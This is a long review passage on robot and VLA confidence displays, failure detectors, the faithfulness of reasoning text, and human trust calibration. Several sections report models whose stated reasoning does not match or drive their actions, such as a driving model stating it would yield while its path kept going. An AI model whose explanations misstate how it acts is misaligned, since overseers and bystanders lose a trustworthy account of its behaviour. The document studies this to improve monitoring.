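Any of these signals can predict the robot's action without causing it. A signal predicts the action if someone who sees it can guess what the robot will do, and it causes the action if changing only the signal changes what the robot does. For example, an outdoor thermometer predicts when the heating will come on, but warming it with your hand won't turn the heating off unless the boiler is wired to it.

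### The spread of the outputs

A model is in some sense sure when it gives nearly all its probability to one option rather than spreading it over several. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a rule for when a robot should ask a person. The robots used a language model to choose the next step and separate software to carry it out. Suppose somebody tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter.

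1. The language model proposes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the program adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each letter a probability.
3. The program keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person, for example which bowl they meant.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that works even if the model's probabilities are badly off. The researchers first collect $N$ example scenes and label the correct option in each. Every scene gets a score

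$$\kappa_i = 1 - (\text{probability the model gave to the correct option})$$

so a high score means that the model nearly missed the right answer. They choose an acceptable error rate $\epsilon$, sort the scores from low to high, and let $\hat q$ be the score in position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. In a new scene, the program keeps an option if its probability is at least $1-\hat q$.

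With nine example scenes and an error rate of 20%, the position is $10 \times 0.8 = 8$. If the sorted scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90, the eighth is 0.70, so $\hat q = 0.70$ and the threshold is $1 - 0.70 = 0.30$. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.48 and the metal bowl 0.35, both stay and the robot asks. If it gives them 0.85 and 0.10, only the plastic bowl stays and the robot goes ahead.

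The options kept include the correct one with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, provided the new scene comes from the same source as the nine examples. Its score is then equally likely to land in any of the ten places in the combined ranking, so it has an 8 in 10 chance of being no higher than the eighth example's score. The guarantee does not hold if the scenes come from different sources, such as when a threshold set in an office kitchen is used in a hospital ward.

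This guarantee is also an average over many possible sets of examples, so an unlucky set of nine could give a poor threshold. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and made the threshold stricter so that the guarantee would hold for 99% of such sets.

In office kitchen trials with a target of 85%, their robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of trials. Without help, it chose correctly 62% of the time. Even with help, it completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee covers only the choice of plan and assumes that the robot can carry it out. An "I'm sure" light based on this method would show the robot's confidence about which bowl to pick up, but the robot could still drop the bowl.

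The guarantee can also hold for a poor model, but the system then asks for help more often. When the researchers switched to GPT-3.5, an older language model that was biased toward the letters D and E regardless of which options they labelled, the system still reached its target but asked for help 86% of the time. People would learn very little from a status light that came on that often.

In this system the displayed quantity causes the action, because a programmer wrote a rule that lets the robot proceed only when one option is left. A VLA has no list of options, since it outputs movements directly. The usual substitute is to run the model several times on the same images and measure how much the movements differ.

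*SAFE* tested this with ten samples per step. On simulated tasks that were new to the detector, the spread of the movements gave a randomly chosen failed run a higher warning score than a randomly chosen successful one 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Taking ten samples made one model 1.5 times slower and another 2.2 times slower.

Samples can disagree even when nothing is wrong. If a gripper can go round a vase on either side, the samples may split evenly between two good paths. *LM-X* (2026), which describes a VLA designed to explain itself, makes the same point about sampling. The spread also doesn't cause the robot's action, because the robot executes one movement and the program uses the others only to calculate the spread. For the spread to affect the action, an engineer would have to add a rule such as "stop if the spread is too large".

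### Detectors that read the network's activations

Activations are the numbers a network computes while it runs. In the VLAs that *SAFE* examined, activations from failing runs tended to be similar, even across different tasks. In one run, the activations moved into this "failure zone" when the robot dropped a pot.

The *SAFE* detector is a second, very small network that reads the activations from the VLA's last layer. Its simpler version turns them into a number between 0 and 1 at each step and adds up the results:

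$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma(g(e_\tau))$$

$e_\tau$ is the list of activations at step $\tau$, $g$ is the small network, and $\sigma$ maps its output to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers trained the network on runs labelled only as successes or failures, without marking when a failure began. They then used conformal prediction to set an alarm threshold that changes during a run. With an allowed error rate of 10%, at most one in ten successful runs should trigger the alarm.

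This limits false alarms but not missed failures. It also requires the new runs to resemble the ones used to set the threshold, which is doubtful for a new task. *FailureSpot* (2026), a later detector, also sets its threshold from successful runs of familiar tasks and then applies it to seven new ones. *SAFECAST* (2026) tries to make *SAFE* more robust to changed conditions by choosing different data for training and for setting the threshold.

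On new simulated tasks, the *SAFE* detector scored 78%, compared with 74% for the best of the other methods. It takes less than a thousandth of a second per step, which is fast enough to drive a lamp. But some warnings would come too late to prevent the failure. In two of the real-robot examples, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or an object had slipped out of the gripper.

People near a robot may also need to know what has gone wrong. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested whether a detector could identify the type of failure. On a real robot, three versions of the detector were right 54–57% of the time on familiar tasks but only 13–22% on new ones, where guessing would give 20%. So on a new task, a lamp might be able to show "something is going wrong", but there is little reason to trust it if it shows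 "missed the grasp".

A detector of this kind only reads the controller's activations, so if an engineer forced its score to zero, the lamp would go off but the arm would keep moving as before. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains that to find out whether an internal number affects the action, someone has to change that number while the robot runs.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, compared a model's activations with the words in its vocabulary and found some that corresponded to speed and direction. Changing these activations changed the robot's behaviour in real time, without retraining. A "moving fast" lamp connected to such an activation would at least show something that can affect the robot's arm.

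That still doesn't prove that the robot normally relies on it, because turning an activation up far beyond its usual range might move the arm even if the model hardly uses that activation in ordinary work. A more careful test, called activation patching, is to copy an activation from one run into another and see whether the action changes to match. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) uses it to find where two VLAs process the wording of an instruction. The paper also cites a study of five VLAs in which averaging the activations across the input destroyed information the action depended on, although the averaged version still looked accurate by the usual measure. A lamp could likewise follow the network closely but miss the part that moves the arm.

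An activation that works for one model can't simply be reused in the next. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that the tools for splitting activations into meaningful features produce a separate set for each model. If a manufacturer replaces a robot's network, engineers will probably have to find the right activations again and repeat the tests before trusting the lamp.

### Text that the robot generates before it moves

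Some VLAs generate a few sentences of reasoning before each movement and use this text as input, along with the images and the instruction. An early version of this method is embodied chain-of-thought. Gemini Robotics 1.5, a Google DeepMind model, turns a goal like sorting clothes into small steps such as moving the gripper closer to the clothes. Its 2025 technical report found that the model got further with multi-step tasks when it generated this reasoning, and that people could read the text to predict what the robot would do next.

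A robot's written reasoning is appealing as a status display because it is in plain language and the robot produces it before acting, but it is reliable only if the robot acts on it. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish reasoning that improves a robot's performance from reasoning that reflects how the robot chose its action. Text can improve performance without reflecting how the robot made its choice.

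The usual training method explains how this can happen. As *Do What You Say* (2025) describes it, developers minimise a weighted sum of two errors:

$$L = \lambda_{\text{reason}} L_{\text{reason}} + \lambda_{\text{act}} L_{\text{act}}$$

The first term is small when the text resembles the example text, and the second when the movements resemble the example movements. Neither term directly measures whether the movement carries out the text. The network can learn to produce the text and the movements from the same camera image.

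Two teams tested this on the same model, DeepThinkVLA, and reached results that seem to conflict. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, replaced the names of objects in the instruction, in the reasoning, or in both. For example, "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran 600 simulated attempts under each condition:

| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
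|---|---|---|
| Correct | Model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Object names replaced | 76.5% |
| Object names replaced | Model's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Object names replaced | Correct | 59.3% |

The last two rows show that the text has a causal effect. Both used the same wrong instruction, and correct reasoning raised success by 47.8 percentage points. This recovered only part of the success lost to the wrong instruction, whereas Trinh and colleagues had predicted a much fuller recovery.

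In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) changed only the robot's reasoning, not its instruction, and ran 100 simulated attempts per condition. The robot succeeded 86% of the time with its own reasoning, 89% with corrected reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no reasoning. It also succeeded 91% of the time when the researchers reversed the action stated in its reasoning, for example from "grasp" to "release". All these differences could be due to chance.

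The most likely explanation is that the reasoning text matters when it contains information the model can't get elsewhere. Trinh and colleagues used ten tasks that all take place in the same scene, so the image didn't show which one the robot was supposed to do. When the instruction was wrong, only the reasoning named the right object. In three other sets of tasks, where the scene revealed more about the task, replacing names in the reasoning reduced success by only 3 to 6 points. When the instruction is correct, the model may hardly need its own reasoning. This doesn't fully explain the results, because Karnik and colleagues also tried wrong object names and saw no drop.

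Whether the robot does what the text describes matters more to a bystander. Karnik and colleagues compared every stated intention to grasp or release something in DeepThinkVLA's text with the gripper's movement over the next ten steps. The gripper moved the stated way in 9.0% of cases, the opposite way in 14.9%, and by no more than 2 millimetres in the rest.

The 9.0% probably makes the text look worse than it is. A robot that is still approaching a bowl can correctly state that it is going to pick it up, even if the gripper won't close within ten steps. But early announcements can't easily explain why the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened when the text was about releasing an object.

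### When a driving model's text matches its path

Experiments on driving models distinguish especially clearly between whether a model's text predicts its planned path and whether the text causes it. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, checked whether the planned path went in the direction given in the text, left or right. They then edited the text and measured how far the path moved.

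A path might shift a little with any change of wording, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning. For scale, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras. The percentages in the last two columns compare each edit with that movement:

| Model | Path matches stated left or right | Path shift after rewriting the decision | Path shift after deleting the text |
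|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 187 of 202 scenes (93%) | 0.20 m (8%) | 0.45 m (19%) |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 scenes (46%) | 0.64 m (19%) | 0.005 m (0.2%) |

AutoVLA's text predicts the turn well but has little influence on it. Changing the content of the text moved the path less than removing the text did. The text and the path probably match because both depend on the same inputs, including the cameras and a driving instruction. A passenger could use the text to anticipate a turn, but editing the text would do little to correct the car's path.

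Alpamayo-1.5 shows the reverse. Its text can move the path, yet the stated direction predicted which way the path went no better than chance. The test may slightly understate the text's accuracy, because Manalu and colleagues judged direction by the side on which the path ended, and a car that nudges left on a road bending right will still end up to the right of its original heading. But if the text described the path well, the "left" and "right" paths should have ended in different places on average, but their median endpoints were 1 centimetre apart.

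Editing this model's text can make it drive better. Karnik and colleagues added a second network that estimates, word by word, whether the reasoning will turn out to be correct, and steers the choice of words when an error looks likely. In 300 difficult simulated clips, the number with a collision fell from 46 to 32. Over all 888 clips, the drop was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

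The effect also depends on the scene. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with contradictory versions in one scene, and the path did not change. One scene is too few to tell how often this happens, but it shows that test results from one stretch of road may not apply to another.

People would most want the text to be right when a rare danger appears. Foutter and colleagues edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 driving scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's text and planned path both responded properly to the hazard, and agreed with each other, in 4.6% of cases. Their own model, trained to keep text and action consistent, did so in 7.6%, or about five scenes. In one scene with a cyclist, Alpamayo-1.5's text stated that the car would yield, but its planned path had the car steer without slowing down. None of the models had been trained on AI-generated images, which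 may have lowered all the scores.

Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove that the text causes the action. Foutter and colleagues point out that a model could write a consistent explanation every time and still compute its path without using the text. Agreement in ordinary driving is therefore a reason to use the text to predict the manoeuvre in similar conditions, but not evidence that the text gives the reason for it.

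### The model's own confidence

A confidence display can use the probabilities that a model like OpenVLA already produces. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) averaged the probabilities of the values chosen for each of the seven parts of a movement. If the probabilities were 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the robot's confidence would be 80%.

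They then tested whether this number was calibrated, meaning that it matched the actual success rate. A robot that starts 50 tasks with about 80% confidence is well calibrated at that level if it completes 40 of them, and overconfident by 20 percentage points if it completes only 30.

Calibration was poor before the first movement, improved until about halfway through the task, and then often got worse again. In one simulated run, a robot trying to put a wine bottle on a rack lost confidence sharply between 20% and 40% of the way through, before it knocked the bottle over. A rule that stopped the robot when its confidence dropped might have prevented this. In another run, the same rule would have stopped a robot that went on to succeed.

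The decline near the end occurs because the number measures the robot's confidence in its next movement, not its chance of completing the task. A robot that has already knocked over the bottle can't complete the task, but it may still assign a high probability to its next movement, such as pulling back its arm. A screen that showed "90% sure" at that moment would badly mislead a viewer about the task, even though the figure was accurate for the arm movement.

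Averaging over a whole run can also hide a brief jump in uncertainty, as *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) describes. Suppose a model's uncertainty is 0.1 for 195 steps and 0.9 for the five steps in which the robot loses its grip. The average is only 0.12. The paper proposes looking at short stretches of the run and keeping the highest value, so that the jump stays visible.

This may partly explain why such numbers did badly in the *SAFE* comparison. Four measures based on the model's probabilities scored 54–62% on new tasks, while guessing would score 50%. These measures could be tested on only two of the four combinations of model and task set. The *SAFE* detector averaged 77% on those two.

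Zollo and Zemel found two ways to make the reported confidence better calibrated. In the first, they reworded the instruction in 20 ways, calculated the confidence for each and took the average, which reduced OpenVLA's calibration error by up to about 40%. In the second, they fitted a correction from past successes and failures. Both methods change only the reported confidence, so the robot still makes the movement it chose for the original instruction.

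A robot's displayed confidence can change without changing what the robot does. A model computes a score for each possible action and converts the scores into probabilities. If it gives "close the gripper" 90% and "open the gripper" 10%, halving both scores changes the probabilities to 75% and 25%. The displayed confidence drops by 15 percentage points, but the robot still closes the gripper because that is still the most likely action.

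This separation is useful because engineers can correct an overconfident display without affecting how the robot moves. It also means that a lower number on the screen doesn't make the robot more careful. If people expect the robot to slow down or ask for help when the display shows 40% confidence, someone has to program it to do so.

Developers can't see the probabilities of some commercial models, so they have to ask the model to state its confidence in words. *Uncertainty in Action* (2025) tested this with AI agents and found that calibration varied considerably between models. Ren and colleagues had also tried asking their language model to answer "certain" or "uncertain", which sometimes worked well but gave users no way to set the success rate they wanted. A stated confidence is also text generated by the model, so it needs to be tested in the same way as the reasoning, by changing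 "certain" to "uncertain" and checking whether the robot acts differently.

Another approach is to train the controller to report its uncertainty from the start. *LM-X* does this with a training error that, for each part of a movement, is roughly

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{(\text{prediction error})^2}{v} + \ln v\right)$$

where $v$ is the variance that the model reports, a measure of how far off it expects to be. If the model reports a small $v$ and makes a large error, the first term becomes very large. If it reports a large $v$ every time to be safe, the second term grows. The total is lowest when $v$ equals the typical squared error, so the model learns to report how wrong it usually is in situations like the current one.

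The model computes the movement and the uncertainty from the same internal features, separating them only at the last step. Changing those features can therefore change both, so the display is more closely tied to the controller than a detector added afterwards would be. But changing only the final uncertainty value doesn't change the movement. Because the model learns its typical error from its training data, *LM-X* doesn't claim that low uncertainty means the robot is safe in unfamiliar conditions. A robot trained in well-lit kitchens could display low uncertainty in a dark one and still miss the cup it is reaching for.

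## How do people adjust their trust to what the robot shows?

An accurate confidence display is useless if people rely on the robot as much when it shows 40% as when it shows 90%. Studies of how people respond to these displays often conflate the trust people report, how much they rely on the robot, and whether that reliance is well placed.

Reported trust is what people tell a researcher, usually as a rating. It can rise without any change in the robot's reliability, as it did after the four-legged robot's apology. Reliance is what people do, such as letting a robot drive or following it to an exit.

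A researcher has to measure the robot as well as the person to find out whether reliance is well placed. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* states this, but its own study had no data on the systems' performance, so it asked users whether they thought their trust was about right. Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues (2013), in *Robot confidence and trust alignment*, set a stricter standard for people who share control with a robot, which is that the user's trust should ideally follow the robot's performance from moment to moment.

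### When is it worth relying on a robot?

Suppose a hospital robot fetches supplies and shows how sure it is that it has picked the right item. A nurse who takes the item without checking saves one minute if it is right and loses four minutes if it is wrong. If she checks first, she neither gains nor loses. When the robot is right with probability $p$, her average gain from not checking is

$$p \times 1 - (1-p) \times 4 = 5p - 4$$

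This is positive only if $p$ is above 0.8, so she should rely on the robot only if it is more than 80% reliable. In general, the threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss.

Now suppose the display shows 90% but the robot is right only 70% of the time. The nurse stops checking because she expects to save half a minute per item (0.9 − 0.4), but she loses half a minute on average (0.7 − 1.2). If the display had shown 70%, she would have checked every item and lost nothing.

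A display that understates the robot's accuracy can also waste time. If it shows 70% and the robot is right 90% of the time, the nurse keeps checking and loses half a minute per item that she could have saved. But if it shows 95% and the true figure is 85%, the error makes no difference to her, because both numbers are above her threshold.

A robot that is right 70% of the time can still be worth using if its display shows when it is likely to be right. Suppose it fetches 50 common items and 50 rare ones, and is right on 95% of the common items and 45% of the rare ones. A nurse who never checks loses 50 minutes compared with checking every item. If the display shows the correct figure for each kind, she can skip the check for common items only and save 37.5 minutes. A display that showed 70% every time would be correct on average but would save her no time.

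### Operators who choose between driving modes

In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) studied operators who could choose how much of the driving to leave to a robot while its reliability changed. Yanco, one of the researchers, describes the set-up in the slides *Designing Robots for Humans*. Operators had to follow the correct path, avoid hitting objects, finish quickly and do secondary tasks, and their pay depended on how well they did all this. Twelve people drove without feedback, and another 16 saw one of two versions of an indicator of the robot's confidence.

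The feedback made no difference to reported trust, but operators chose better between the modes. A single trust rating doesn't capture whether an operator has learned when to rely on the robot. She might rate it six out of ten with or without an indicator, but still use the indicator to decide when to take over.

Operators who received feedback also had a higher workload and switched modes more often. Yanco therefore advises designers to give feedback only when the robot is failing. That would reduce their workload, but as with NEO's ear rings, people could then take a broken display to mean that the robot is working well.

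In this experiment, participants without feedback were 37 years old on average and those with it were 22, so age could explain some of the difference in switching. The groups, of 12 and 16 people, were also too small to reveal anything but a large difference in trust. According to the project's own report, on the grants database Grantome, status feedback can improve trust, which doesn't fit well with the experiment's finding of no difference in trust. The report also says that operators trusted the robot more when they were less aware of its situation, which is a good reason not to treat high trust as a sign of a good display.

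Desai and colleagues also found that the usual way of measuring trust, a questionnaire after the run, misses some changes in trust during the run. When the robot became unreliable early in the run, operators lost trust at the time, but the final questionnaire didn't show the loss. Trust also lagged behind changes in the robot's reliability. An operator whose trust lags will rely on the robot too much just after it gets worse and too little just after it recovers.

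In *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025), operators who saw added high-level descriptions of the robot's situation felt less workload and changed the level of autonomy faster when they needed to. Perhaps the descriptions told them things they would otherwise have had to work out from the camera picture, whereas a confidence indicator is one more thing to watch.

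Another way to save attention is to give the information before the task. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, ran an online navigation task in which the robot first reported a prediction of its own performance. People then divided control to match the robot's ability more closely, and performance improved. Their reported trust rose only a little, so, as with Desai and colleagues, people's behaviour changed more than their ratings.

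### Warnings that people don't act on

People can also distrust a robot and keep using it. *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes* (Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues, 2012) revisits an earlier experiment in which people drove a real robot through a slalom course. After each wrong turn, a voice message told the operator the number of wrong turns so far and what they had cost.

Operators changed modes 400 times in the runs with changing reliability, and only 39 of these changes followed a warning. Among people who switched after a warning, those who had let more warnings pass tended to report lower trust (correlation of −0.40), but they also tended to leave the robot in full autonomy for more of the run (+0.42).

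The researchers suggest that when a robot keeps failing, people can't tell its mistakes from their own and settle for the easier way of driving. A simpler possibility is that people who leave an unreliable robot in charge for longer see it make more wrong turns, so they hear more warnings and have good reason to rate it badly. Either way, a designer who looked only at the trust ratings would think the warnings had made these people careful.

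### A percentage on the front of a car

A pedestrian has much less time than an operator to consider a percentage. Luo and colleagues put 26 people on a virtual street at night, where a driverless car approached at 30 km/h, began to brake 35 metres away and projected a green zebra crossing when it stopped. In two of the four conditions, a screen on the front showed "Pedestrian Detected" with either 90% or 20%. In the other two, the car showed no percentage and slowed unevenly, much more roughly in the condition meant to suggest low confidence.

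People trusted the car more, and felt safer, when its signals suggested high confidence. But no model had produced the percentages, and the car always yielded, so it was just as reliable at 20% as at 90%. The experiment therefore shows that a number can change how much people trust the car, but not that it makes their trust more accurate.

People also trusted the car more in the conditions with a percentage than in those with uneven braking. But the cars with a percentage also braked smoothly, and jerky braking is a good reason to distrust a car, whatever the braking is meant to express. The difference therefore doesn't show that the number itself built trust.

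It is not obvious how a pedestrian should have read the number. In interviews, seven people took it for the car's confidence or certainty, six for how accurately it had detected them, and four for its battery level. The researchers meant it to show confidence about whether the pedestrian wanted to cross, and they designed the car to stop when it was unsure, so it could show 20% and brake as a precaution. One participant said they would wait at 20% and cross at 90%, which makes sense only if the number is the chance that the car will stop.

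Even on that reading, 90% is far too low. If being hit is only a thousand times as bad as a short wait, the threshold from the nurse's example becomes 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%. The participant who said that even 95% felt unsafe understood the risk better than participants did on average, judging by their trust ratings. A percentage display that suits a supply robot may not suit a car, because people need to know whether the car has stopped.

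The effect may also depend on how much is at stake. Luo and colleagues cite a study in which confidence displays on delivery robots made the robots seem more predictable but had no clear effect on most other measures.

### Past performance against what the robot shows

People who have seen a robot work can compare its display with its past performance. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, tested how much one failure affects people's willingness to follow a robot. Before each of two virtual mazes, participants chose whether to follow a guide robot. The robot went straight to the exit, took a long detour, or stopped in a corner that wasn't the exit. It behaved the same way in both rounds, but participants didn't know it would.

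In the first experiment, with 106 people, a quick exit earned a bonus of up to a dollar. In the second, with 129 people, the screen announced an emergency and a timer counted down the seconds left to "survive". The table covers people who had followed the robot in the first maze:

| Experiment | Robot in first maze | Used it again | Reported trusting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | Went straight to the exit | 83% | 80% |
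| Bonus | Failed | 70% | 40% |
| Emergency | Went straight to the exit | 97% | 90% |
| Emergency | Failed | About 50% | About 35% |

When only money was at stake, many people followed a robot that they said they didn't trust. Of the 42 who used a robot again after it failed, 15 said they were curious, and others thought it was still better than searching alone. According to the instructions, people typically earned about $1 with a good robot, nothing with a bad one, and about 50 cents without one, so following the robot made sense only if it had a better than even chance of doing well. In the simulated emergency, people's use of the robot and their reported trust in it fell together.

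The same researchers got a very different result with a real robot in a real building. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), 26 people followed a robot to a room and later came out to artificial smoke and a fire alarm. All 26 followed the robot again, although it had guided half of them badly a few minutes before.

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes a robot that a hidden researcher controlled. It had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, and in the smoke it was lit with red LEDs and pointed with white arms. It directed people to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had used to come in. Some of the 42 volunteers in the whole project had earlier seen the robot stop moving and heard an experimenter say it was broken, but they followed it too.

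In another variant, the robot pointed to a dark room partly blocked by furniture. According to Gizmodo, two of the six people squeezed past a couch and went in, two stood by the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left by the emergency exit. All six said afterwards that they wouldn't trust it again.

The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure for people under time pressure. Other differences from the online mazes could matter as much. Online, people decided in advance whether to have a robot, while in the corridor it was already there and pointing. The people in the corridor had also seen it fail at finding a meeting room, but could reasonably suppose that a robot labelled for emergencies was better at those. The back exit was a real exit, so following the robot there was not foolish in itself. The dark room is better evidence of overtrust, but six people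 are too few to show how common it is.

In less urgent settings, people seem to rely more on an AI's record of successes and failures than on its stated confidence. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) summarises an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin on this. The AI's stated confidence affected whether people believed its answers were correct, but the accuracy they had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted those answers.

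Experience can therefore correct a misleading display, but slowly. The supply robot shows 90% but is right 70% of the time. After ten items, about one nurse in seven would have seen it get at least nine right, and would think the display was accurate. A hospital visitor, who may meet the robot only once, has no past results to judge it by.

### Cues that appear when people rely too much

A steady display is easy to ignore, even when it is accurate. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) had 116 people inspect roads for potholes with a simulated drone. At each checkpoint, people could inspect the picture themselves or leave it to the drone. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in bad weather. The researchers designed the pictures so that people would be right more than 75% of the time.

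Here the person can do the inspection instead of the drone, so the rule is simpler than the nurse's. Whichever of the two is more likely to be right should do it. Okamura and Yamada define over-trust as believing that the drone is the better inspector when the person is. Nobody can observe that belief directly, so their software infers it from the person's choices.

An indicator in the corner of the screen always showed the drone's current reliability. People in the comparison group who were relying on the drone too much kept doing so, even though the indicator had dropped and they could see the road picture next to each automatic result.

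The other groups also got a trust calibration cue, a short signal that prompts people to think again. It was a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with eyes or the text "This choice might not be a good idea". People got the cue when they chose the drone in bad weather and had done the same at at least one of the previous two checkpoints. For example, someone who chose the drone at checkpoint 11, inspected checkpoint 12 personally and chose the drone again at 13 would get the cue at 13.

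The cues changed people's choices, and one of the cue groups was reliably better at detecting potholes than the group without cues. A likely reason is that the cue came just after a doubtful choice and didn't require people to keep watching the corner of the screen.

The method works only if the software can detect when the drone is performing worse than the person. That was easy here because the researchers had set the drone's reliability themselves. A real drone would have to detect that fog was spoiling its inspections, and fog could make that estimate unreliable too. Sometimes a robot also shouldn't try to correct people's trust. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021) argues that a person may seem to mistrust a robot because they are angry, distracted or frustrated, and that the robot should then leave them alone.

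### When does showing uncertainty help?

A robot's confidence figure can help people decide when to follow its advice only if it tends to be higher when the robot is right. *How Confidence Information Influences Trust and Reliance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wolff, 2022) simulated a search for disaster victims in which a robot recommended medical help for each victim and was right 70% of the time. Its confidence figures also averaged 70%, but the researchers assigned them to victims at random, so a higher figure didn't mean the robot was more likely to be right.

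Trust was slightly higher with the figures than without (5.34 against 5.20 out of 7 in one mission, 5.14 against 5.09 in the other). The thesis's abstract reports this as an increase, but the difference was not statistically significant. People followed about 70% of the recommendations with or without the figures, and Wolff concludes that their reliance was well calibrated.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the measure counts how many recommendations people accepted, not which ones. Of the 20 recommendations, 14 were right. A participant who accepted only those 14 would get the same score as one who accepted 14 at random, including about four of the six wrong ones. The researchers had also told everyone in advance that the robot was right 70% of the time, which may be why the total was so close to that figure.

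*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) compared two image classifiers that were both right 80% of the time. One used a poor measure of its confidence, and the other used a better one, trained to tell correct labels from incorrect ones. Each requested the person's help when its confidence was low. In the first round, people reported about 34% more trust in the classifier with the better measure.

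This isn't necessarily overtrust, even though both classifiers made the same number of mistakes. A machine that asks for help in the right places is more useful to work with, and the teams that worked with it also labelled more images correctly. But each round had only eight participants, all recruited at the company that built the system.

Poelitz and colleagues tested the same idea with 210 people and an AI system that picked puzzle pieces from a person's description. Participants read a recorded exchange and judged whether the AI had picked the right piece. When they saw only the AI's usual message, they accepted 78% of the wrong picks and couldn't distinguish them from the right ones. Another version of the message described the chosen piece precisely and included an expression of doubt when the researchers knew the pick was wrong. With that version, people accepted only 36% of the wrong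 picks but still accepted 74% of the right ones.

The nurse example shows how much this could matter, because accepting a wrong move there loses four times what accepting a right one gains. Suppose a robot is right 70 times in 100, and people without a warning accept 78% of its moves, right or wrong. They gain 54.6 and lose 93.6, which leaves them 39 worse off than if they had never relied on it. With the precise messages and well-placed warnings, they gain 51.8 and lose 43.2, which leaves them 8.6 better off.

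Poelitz and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues in which vague expressions of doubt, such as starting an answer with "I'm not sure", made people less confident and less likely to accept the answer but did not make their decisions more accurate. Suppose such phrases cut acceptance from 78% to 50% for right and wrong moves alike. With the robot that is right 70% of the time, people would lose 25 instead of 39, because they would use it less. With one that is right 90% of the time, they would gain 25 instead of 39. Lowering trust across the board therefore helps only when the robot is not good enough to rely on, and then it would be simpler to tell people not to rely on it.

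Even a well-placed warning helps only if the person who sees it can act on it. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, which the same paper describes, people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions were no better, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. When the robot is unsure about a box, a nurse can read the label. If she couldn't identify the item either, a low confidence score would only worry her.

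The main difficulty is attaching warnings to the right cases. In the puzzle study, the researchers knew which moves were wrong, but that information isn't available to a robot. When they placed the same expressions of doubt according to the AI's own uncertainty, people took the doubt seriously but decided no better, and the warnings could do more harm than good. The AI's uncertainty was higher for a wrong move than for a right one about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. The *SAFE* detector for robot controllers scored 78% on a similar measure with new simulated tasks, so warnings based on a detector like that might serve people better.

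## What do people do when the display is wrong?

The clearest evidence on false displays comes from experiments with driverless cars, where researchers can record when the signal came on, whether the car slowed and when the pedestrian stepped into the road. The risk is also clear, because a pedestrian who believes a false "I'm stopping" signal may walk in front of a moving car.

Designers have proposed many external vehicle displays. Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019), in *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, mention a Mercedes-Benz concept car that projects a crosswalk onto the road, and another car whose front grille smiles when it is safe to cross. Cars on public roads use plainer signals. Besides the usual indicators and brake lights, a few makers add their own. Waymo has used the domes on its robotaxis' roofs to show pedestrians that the car is yielding. In 2023,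 Mercedes-Benz obtained permission in California and Nevada to use turquoise lights, which show only that the car is driving itself. Experiments with false signals mostly concern yielding signals like Waymo's because these, unlike the turquoise lights, give pedestrians a reason to step out.

### A light that meant "yielding"

In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020) had 60 people each cross a virtual city street 50 times. Projectors displayed the street in a room nine metres long, so people could walk freely and see their own bodies. At each crossing, a car came round a blind bend at 48 km/h and either stopped three metres short of the person or drove past.

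The researchers told participants beforehand that a pulsing white band of light around the car meant it was yielding. If the band was dark, the car might or might not yield. In every block of 12 crossings, the car yielded with the light on six times, yielded with the light off twice, and drove past with the light off four times. For half the participants, the light came on one second before the car began to brake, and for the other half, one second after.

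At the 37th and 50th crossings, the light came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car did not slow down.

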